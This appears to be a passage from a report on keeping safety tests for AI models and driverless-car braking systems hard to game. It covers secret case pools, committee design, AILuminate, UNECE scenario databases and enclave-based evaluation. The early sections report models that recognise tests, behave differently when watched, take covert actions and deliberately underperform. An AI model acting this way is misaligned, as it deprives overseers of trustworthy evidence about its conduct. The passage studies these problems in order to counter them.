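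Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. Changing awareness directly gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing transcripts in which a model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't.

Not every model responds this way. In a small personal experiment, *What does Claude do when it knows you're watching?*, Claude Opus 4.7's answers stayed largely the same when prompts mentioned evaluation. The model brought up being evaluated in 7 of 150 answers to threatening prompts and in none of the 300 others. But the experiment measured things like how often the model hedged, and a model could hedge just as often when watched and still cheat less.

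Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour either. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark called Apollo's scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" (traps for badly behaved models) but still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed. For such a model, f₁ could be higher than f₂, in which case a test would make it look worse than it is in use.

There is strong evidence that models notice when they are being tested, but their remarks are an unreliable measure of whether they have noticed. Some models act differently in some settings, but nobody has published a figure for how much safer Mythos 5.2 looks in tests than it is in use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better in the replayed AISI security incident because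 of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

### Making tests more like ordinary use

Varying only the details of a scenario is a poor way to keep a model from recognising a test, as Anthropic found with Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic used many variants of three extreme situations, in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. It withheld the full results because, according to the explanation Willison quotes, the model often said it was being tested, and the variants were so similar that Anthropic expected it also knew when it didn't say so.

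A testing body can start by building tests from the tasks, files and interruptions that the system meets in ordinary work. AISI has used Petri, an open-source program for alignment tests, to build a tool that simulates realistic deployment settings. To check how realistic its tests are, the testing body could mix 200 test records with 200 from real use and ask independent reviewers to sort the two kinds. If the reviewers get 90 per cent right, some feature of the tests makes them easy to recognise. If they get half right, the tests are hard for those reviewers to spot, though the system may still detect something they missed.

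A good result deserves less weight if the system probably recognised the test, but a bad result remains useful even then. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. The model may be wrong, as Mythos 5 was when its target was a real person.

### Checking tests against real use

Cases sampled from real use avoid much of the problem, because nobody staged them. Roadside sensors, for example, can measure the exhaust of passing cars. Each reading lasts less than a second and is weak evidence about a single car, but thousands of readings can show that a car model emits far more than its test results suggest. For language models, reviewers can judge a random sample of completed tasks by the same criteria as the test.

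Suppose a system fails 3 of 1,000 test cases, and reviewers find 30 failures in 1,000 similar tasks from real use. The difference is 2.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The system may have recognised the tests, but customers may also have brought harder tasks. The testing body should therefore match the two samples by type of task, then look for clues in the test setting that could have shown the system it was being tested. Records of real use also leave out most near misses.

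The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that controls should depend less on tests before release and more on releasing a model in stages, monitoring it live and renewing its authorisation. This gives the authority evidence from real use before millions of people rely on the system, but it also exposes the first users to some of the risk that the test was supposed to remove.

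Privacy limits how much a testing body can sample from records of use, which can contain medical questions, company secrets or someone's daily route to work. Reviewers can ask for consent and delete names, but people who consent may use the system differently from those who refuse, and a test made from a heavily edited record may look artificial.

Reviewing records is also expensive when failures are rare. By the 3/n rule, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 random records and find no failures to show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 tasks. At a hypothetical $2 a record, that would cost $600,000 for one version of one system.

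Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The agents in AISI's July incident had internet access because real attackers have it. AISI then paused its highest-risk security tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its changes before resuming most of its work: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of each run and a review of how it designs tests. Some of those limits may make a test easier to recognise. Road testing has the same difficulty, since no authority can put a real pedestrian in front of a car to test whether it brakes.

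## How a technical committee could run the tests

To stop developers tuning systems to the coming test cases, a committee has to divide its work so that nobody with a product to sell can see or choose those cases. The design below is for a hypothetical authority that approves pedestrian-braking software, tests it mostly in simulation and repeats some cases on a track.

### Who does which job

The authority appoints nine members: four specialists in testing and statistics, two in road safety, two officials and one representative for pedestrians. They publish their financial interests. The committee excludes anyone who works for, advises or owns shares in a company it tests, and members may not take a job with such a company for two years after they leave.

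These rules exclude many of the people who know most about braking systems. A separate panel of manufacturers' engineers therefore comments publicly on the declared domain and warns the committee about situations no car could handle. The panel never sees the secret cases.

| Job | Who does it | Secret cases they see |
|---|---|---|
| Set the domain, pass mark and timetable | The committee, after public comment | None |
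| Write cases | At least three outside suppliers | Their own |
| Check cases | Reviewers who wrote none of them | Those under review |
| Draw cases | A clerk, using a published program | Case numbers only |
| Run the tests | A laboratory | Those drawn |
| Hear appeals | Three people from outside the committee | Those in dispute |

With this division, a dishonest supplier can reveal only its own cases. The clerk could help a favoured company only by choosing the random seed, and a published rule like SMT-COMP's prevents that. The laboratory is a bigger risk because it sees every case it runs. In European vehicle approval, the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has a reason to please it. For these tests, the authority should assign the laboratory and pay it from fees.

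A manufacturer can appeal on the grounds that a case lies outside the domain, that no car could have passed it, that the pass criterion was wrong or that the laboratory made a mistake. But companies appeal only against failures, so appeals can only raise scores. The panel should therefore check some passed cases too. Suppose a car fails 10 of 300 cases when the limit is eight, and the panel removes three of the ten as faulty. The car now has seven failures and passes. If the panel also checks ten passed cases and finds that the laboratory missed a collision in one of them, there may be more missed failures among the other 280, and the approval should wait. When the panel removes a case, the committee rescores every system that was tested on it.

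### What developers may know

The committee should publish information that helps developers improve a system across the whole domain, and withhold anything that helps only with particular cases. It should publish the domain, how often each value occurs in it, the pass mark, the program that draws the cases, and every retired case with its past results. It should keep the pool of unused cases, the reserve and the next draw secret. MLCommons (2026), an association of companies and researchers that runs the AILuminate safety test for chatbots, similarly keeps its test questions private but wants outsiders to be able to criticise the rules for choosing and retiring them.

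Outsiders also need a way to tell that nobody has altered a secret case. The committee publishes a digital fingerprint of each case when it enters the pool, and when the committee retires the case, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. The committee should add a long random string to each case before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise a developer could compute the fingerprints of all 16,524 whole-number versions of the pedestrian scenario and see which ones matched those the committee had published.

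The committee announces a change to the domain twelve months before it takes effect, or thirty-six months before if cars will need new sensors. It gives no notice of the draw.

The committee allows each system two attempts a year, and the company must explain what it changed before the second. If each attempt uses 300 random cases and allows up to eight failures, a system that fails in 5 per cent of the domain has a 7 per cent chance of passing at least one of the two.

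### One year in numbers

The committee starts the year with 6,000 secret cases and tests 20 systems. Each system faces four sets of cases:

- 300 drawn at random from the pool, of which it may fail up to eight
- 100 based on 20 past failures, with five cases for each failure, of which it must pass at least four
- 300 retired cases, which don't count towards approval but are needed to measure the generalisation gap
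- 10 of the random cases again, this time on a track, to check the simulator

The separate pass mark for each past failure allows a system to get an occasional case wrong. A system that passes 99 per cent of such cases would meet all 20 pass marks about 98 per cent of the time.

| What happens to the pool | Change |
|---|---|
| January: the committee retires and publishes the oldest cases | −1,500 |
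| January: new cases enter | +1,600 |
| September: a supplier loses a laptop, and the committee withdraws the cases on it | −400 |
| September: reserve cases replace them | +400 |
| All year: manufacturers see the cases their systems failed, which then leave the pool | −100 |

The suppliers wrote 3,000 cases the year before. Reviewers rejected 800, and the committee put 1,600 in the pool and 600 in reserve. At a hypothetical $500 a case, writing all 3,000 cost $1.5 million, or $75,000 for each system tested.

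In June an approved car kills a pedestrian who is pushing a wheelchair across a dark road. Within a month the committee turns the crash into a broader scenario and describes it to every manufacturer without revealing the test cases. A month later the laboratory tests each system already on sale on 59 new cases from the scenario. If a system passes all 59, the committee can be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than 5 per cent of such cases. New systems must handle the scenario from September, when it becomes the twenty-first past failure on the list.

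The lost laptop should have little effect on test results, because its 400 cases are a fifteenth of the pool and a system's draw of 300 would include about 20 of them. If a company had obtained all 400, a system that fails in 5 per cent of the domain would pass only about one extra case. The committee can replace the lost cases and, after checking whether any system did unusually well on them, let the year's approvals stand. If the whole pool leaked, the committee would have to suspend approvals until it had written a new pool.

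### How existing bodies compare

| | Who writes the cases | What developers can't see | How the tests change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN vehicle forum (automated driving) | Mostly manufacturers | Which track tests an authority will choose | Governments amend the rules over several years | No shared scenario database |
| Solver competitions | Researchers, including entrants | The coming draw | A new draw every year | SMT-COMP's scrambler hid almost nothing for years |
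| AILuminate | Three paid suppliers | 12,000 official questions and the automatic judge | Reserve questions can replace old ones | Companies' servers receive the questions |
| NIST face recognition | NIST, from government photographs | The photographs | NIST adds new collections | Some photographs stay in use for years |

A committee could get new cases at little cost by asking manufacturers to supply them. The SAT Competition, a contest for programs that solve logic puzzles, has done this with its entrants since 2017, asking each for about 20 new problems. If 20 manufacturers each supplied 50 cases, each would know only a twentieth of the total, and the clerk could leave a company's own cases out of that company's test.

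In NIST's face-recognition tests, companies submit finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies never see. They may submit a new version only every few months, which limits how much they can learn from their scores. NIST can also change the tests quickly when conditions change. In July 2020, after the pandemic had made masks common, it drew digital masks on existing photographs and tested 89 programs that companies had submitted earlier. Even the best failed to match about 5 per cent of the masked faces, and many otherwise competent programs failed on 20 to 50 per cent. However, the software a company submits may differ from the product it sells.

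### The UN database that nobody built

Governments agree international vehicle rules in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts. UNECE's *Multi-User Scenario Catalogue for CAVs (MUSICC)* (2019) records that in June 2019 the UK asked the forum to consider an independent scenario database for regulators. Manufacturers were already building databases for their own research and product development. The UK wanted a separate one for simulated and physical tests, stored at UNECE and overseen by the governments that apply the rules. France supported the idea, and Japan said the forum already shared this vision. Germany was interested but warned that the database would be difficult to set up.

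Balcombe (2020) described a possible compromise in slides on certifying automated vehicles. A common international database of scenarios was the ideal, but the timetable was tight and scenarios differed between countries, so manufacturers might first build their own databases in a standard format and merge them later. That would have been quicker, but until the databases were merged, each manufacturer would have been writing much of its own test.

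By November 2023 the UK, which had suggested a dedicated database, was unsure whether UNECE needed one and asked who would use and maintain it. The expert group on test methods had no time to create one. UNECE's *Scenario-based assessments* (2026) reports that at a workshop in Paris in November 2025 the discussion moved from a database to a tool for sharing information. Under UNECE's *Proposal of terms of reference for the task force*, which came seven years after the UK's suggestion, a new task force would have two years to work out how countries should exchange information about scenarios, but could not propose a regulatory database or any scenarios for use in regulations.

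In these records, the obstacles are time, upkeep and responsibility, and there is no open opposition from manufacturers. The manufacturers' international association supported the plan to share information, though that commits them to far less than a test database would. A database also needs permanent staff and a budget, which a forum of visiting delegates can't easily provide. The invented committee would need both from the start.

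The forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires manufacturers to argue in writing that their system is safe, to test it in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and to monitor it after sale. A parallel text, draft UN Regulation 185, takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Final drafts of the next round of amendments are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

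If a committee had to amend an international regulation before it could test for the wheelchair crash, the test would come years late. So the regulation should set the domain and the procedure, and let the assessor choose the cases. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles already does this in part. It lists scenarios, but lets the approval authority choose which functions to test on a track and use scenarios that aren't on the list.

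SAE, an engineering standards body, has suggested similar powers for the UN rules. Under SAE's *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026), an assessor could ask the manufacturer for evidence on scenarios it had left out, and vary the ones it had tested. SAE's *Confirmatory testing/approval of manufacturer's scenarios* (2026) adds that the assessor's own tests should check whether the manufacturer's results are accurate. These powers would be an improvement, but the manufacturer would learn about each extra scenario and supply the evidence itself under an agreed protocol. When asking for that evidence, the assessor should name only the scenario and keep some exact values back for its own tests.

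### AILuminate's secret questions

AILuminate tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers in 12 areas, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons commissioned 24,000 questions for it and split them at random into two halves (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). One half is for practice, and a tenth of that half is public. The other half is secret and decides the grade. Because the split was random, the gap between a developer's practice and official scores is a fair measure of tuning.

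MLCommons separated some of the jobs. Six members scored the companies that applied to write questions, and a seventh managed the process but did no scoring. However, the working group is open to anyone, and one of the benchmark's three chairs worked at Google, whose chatbots the benchmark grades. Sponsoring companies could also choose to have their systems included in the first results. None of this shows favouritism, and a voluntary benchmark needs the industry's help and money, but an authority that can refuse a product should not accept the same arrangement.

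The rules against tuning are strict. A company may not, for example, train a chatbot to refuse whole topics because the benchmark covers them. Even an accidental breach can lead to a permanent ban. That threat probably deters large companies less than it seems to, because banning a leading chatbot would make the benchmark less useful to its readers.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't protect the judge, the group of language models that marks each answer as safe or unsafe. MLCommons keeps the judge's design confidential so that nobody can build a copy into a chatbot, but it also offers an online practice test that uses the same judge. A developer who practised often enough could learn what kinds of answer the judge marks as safe without seeing an official question. This is another case of adaptive overfitting, and the same remedies apply. The judge also makes mistakes, mostly by marking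 safe answers as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues consider these mistakes the largest known source of error in the grades.

MLCommons now plans to replace questions when statistics show that they are no longer useful, for example because every system passes them, rather than on a fixed date. After each change, it will check that all 12 areas still have enough questions and commission new ones to fill any gaps. This works well for telling systems apart. But if an authority wants to measure a failure rate, dropping every easy case would make the test harder than real use. It should replace each case it drops with a new one from the same part of the domain.

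According to MLCommons, AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity under a framework called BenchRisk, while the median of 26 benchmarks was 5. BenchRisk measures the precautions a benchmark takes against known kinds of failure, so the score doesn't show how much tuning has happened. The AILuminate paper contains an early checklist of this kind, which the benchmark's own organisers filled in. If BenchRisk grew out of this checklist, they knew the criteria before AILuminate was scored.

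### Testing without handing over secrets

A company may refuse to give its software to an examiner, and an examiner can't give secret cases to the company. The cheapest solution is for a separate team inside the company to keep the cases. Durand, who worked at the self-flying aircraft company Xwing, proposes such a "certification set" with Dubois and Moss in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Under their proposal, a quality or certification team holds the set and developers never see it. The company records every version of the data so that it can later show that no example from the set influenced the system. This guards against accidental leaks but offers less protection against deliberate ones, because both teams work for the same employer and want the product approved.

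NIST's method removes that conflict because a public body holds the cases and runs the software, but companies have to trust that body with their product. Many will send in a compiled face-recognition program, but the makers of the largest language models guard their model files very closely. Testers therefore usually send questions to the company's servers, where the company could record them. MLCommons relies on agreements with the companies to run its tests, and how well those agreements work depends on the examiner's ability to notice a breach.

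Secure computation lets several computers compute a result together without revealing the inputs to any of them. Suppose one party's secret number is 7 and another's is 5. The first splits 7 into 12, −9 and 4, and sends one piece to each of three servers. The second does the same with 5, splitting it into 3, 8 and −6. Each server adds its two pieces and publishes the result. The three results are 15, −1 and −2, which sum to 12. The total is now public, but no server has enough information to reveal either number. More elaborate versions of this method can run a whole model on a secret test case.

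Buchsbaum and colleagues tried this with a small model that predicts the return on a loan from 48 facts about the borrower. Three rented servers took 15.4 seconds to make one prediction, and the secrets were safe as long as no more than one server was compromised. The time grows in proportion to the size of the model, so a model a million times larger would take about six months per prediction with the same method. Newer methods are faster, but the computation required is still a serious obstacle for large models.

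They also worked out how to reuse the secret cases. The examiner adds random noise to each score and announces only "pass" or "fail". With n cases, it can then test roughly n² systems before it needs new ones, even if developers respond to each verdict. However, by the researchers' formulas, the guarantee requires about 6 million cases to distinguish systems 10 points above the pass mark from systems 10 points below it with 90 per cent confidence. As with Thresholdout, far fewer would probably be enough in practice.

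A secure enclave is a faster alternative. It is a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and can prove what program it is running. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google used enclaves in August 2026 to have outsiders test one of its Gemini models. The enclaves hid the model from the testers and the questions from Google. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that one tester used unreleased MLCommons questions and that Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. Anthropic and the UK's AISI had tried this in 2024, but only with a public model and public questions.

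The pilot is good evidence that the method works on a real commercial model, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller and older ones. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers had to trust the hardware to protect against the company they were testing. An enclave also can't show that customers receive the model that passed. To check this, the authority has to compare fingerprints of the tested and released versions. None of these methods can hide a test from a car on a track, because the car has to detect the dummy in order to brake.

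### Complaints to expect

Manufacturers spend years on a design and want to know what will count as a pass. The committee can tell them without revealing the test cases, because it publishes the domain and the pass mark a year ahead and the draw adds no new requirement. European law already works this way. Under the 2022 regulation, pass criteria must cover all safety-relevant combinations of conditions that may occur within the approved range, and the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is also safe in conditions nobody tested. But it also requires scenarios that cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations", which two authorities could easily interpret differently. Manufacturers can fairly complain wherever the domain is defined by phrases like this instead of numbers.

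Secrecy can also hide bad tests. Unlike the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the committee's cases stay hidden for up to four years, though a company sees any that its system fails. To find faults sooner, the committee can run stored older systems on each new case and look closely at any case that good systems fail and poor ones pass. It can also pay outsiders for every fault they find in the retired cases. If they find 30 faulty cases among 1,500, the pool of 6,000 probably contains about 120, and a draw of 300 about six. That fault rate of 2 per cent is far too high for this test because, if no system can pass a faulty case, even a perfect one would exceed its eight permitted failures 15 per cent of the time.

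Industry influence is hardest to spot when it affects what the committee leaves out of the tests. A manufacturer whose cameras struggle at dusk doesn't need to see the secret cases if it can persuade the committee that driving at dusk is too rare to test. The hypothetical committee can still benefit from engineers' advice, as Euro NCAP did, if it takes that advice in public. It should record who asked for each exclusion, publish crash figures for the excluded conditions, and test a few cases in those conditions without counting the results towards approval.

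A fee of $75,000 is trivial for a large carmaker, but for a company that sells 2,000 cars it comes to $37.50 a car. If the 20 systems go into 10 million cars a year, the authority could raise the same total by charging 15 cents a car, and the small company would pay $300. Retired cases also help small companies, which can practise on 1,500 more each year without paying anyone to write them. Changing the fee doesn't reduce the work of preparing for the whole domain, which is harder for a small engineering team. The authority could let such a company declare a narrower domain, such as low speeds in one city, if it sells the system only for use there.

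### Old approvals and new versions

A system that passed last year may fail this year without having changed, because the cases are different. If it fails in 2 per cent of the domain, it has a 15 per cent chance of failing each time it takes the test. Before withdrawing an approval over one such result, the authority should draw another 1,500 cases and allow up to 45 failures. The same system would pass this larger test more than 99 per cent of the time, while one that fails in 5 per cent of the domain would almost never pass.

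If the committee has widened the domain, old systems may fail because nobody designed them for the new part. MLCommons requires companies to label results from withdrawn versions of its benchmark "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". That is reasonable advice for someone choosing a chatbot, but an authority can't declare a million cars obsolete whenever it updates a test. It could instead let each approval run for a fixed period under the old domain. Similarly, under the European regulation, the certificate for a manufacturer's safety management lasts up to three years, and the authority must withdraw it sooner if it finds serious breaches that the manufacturer doesn't fix at once.

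The authority can't wait three years to respond to a dangerous failure, but it has options short of a complete ban. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose approving a system for particular uses in particular places, and revising those approvals as evidence comes in. In their example, a delivery drone must land wherever it loses its radio connection. It might be safe enough in a suburb but not among tall buildings, where it would lose the connection more often. They compare this to how US regulators approve a medicine for limited uses first and broader ones later.

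After the wheelchair crash, an authority could let a driverless taxi with the same fault continue by day but not at night. If the fault is in an ordinary car's emergency braking, the authority should instead order a repair and stop new sales until the manufacturer has one. Switching the system off would leave the driver with no automatic braking at all, which is probably worse than braking that misses wheelchairs.

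Under the strict rule in MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, any change that affects how the whole system works makes it a different system, so an updated system may need a new test. The rule prevents a company from passing with one version and selling another, but a carmaker that updates its software every two weeks could need 26 tests a year. The laboratory could make this manageable by running 300 new random cases overnight in simulation and returning only a pass or a fail. A good system, which fails in 1 per cent of the domain, would still have about a 9 per cent chance of failing at least one test a year by bad luck, so a fail should lead to the larger draw before the authority acts.

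An urgent safety repair shouldn't have to wait even that long. The manufacturer can release it at once, send the laboratory the same version and withdraw it if the tests show that it has made something else worse. The authority also needs to know what software cars are running after approval. According to the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the UK plans to monitor whether automated vehicles continue to drive safely and legally once in use. An inspector could also borrow a few cars from their owners each month and compare their software's fingerprint with the approved one.
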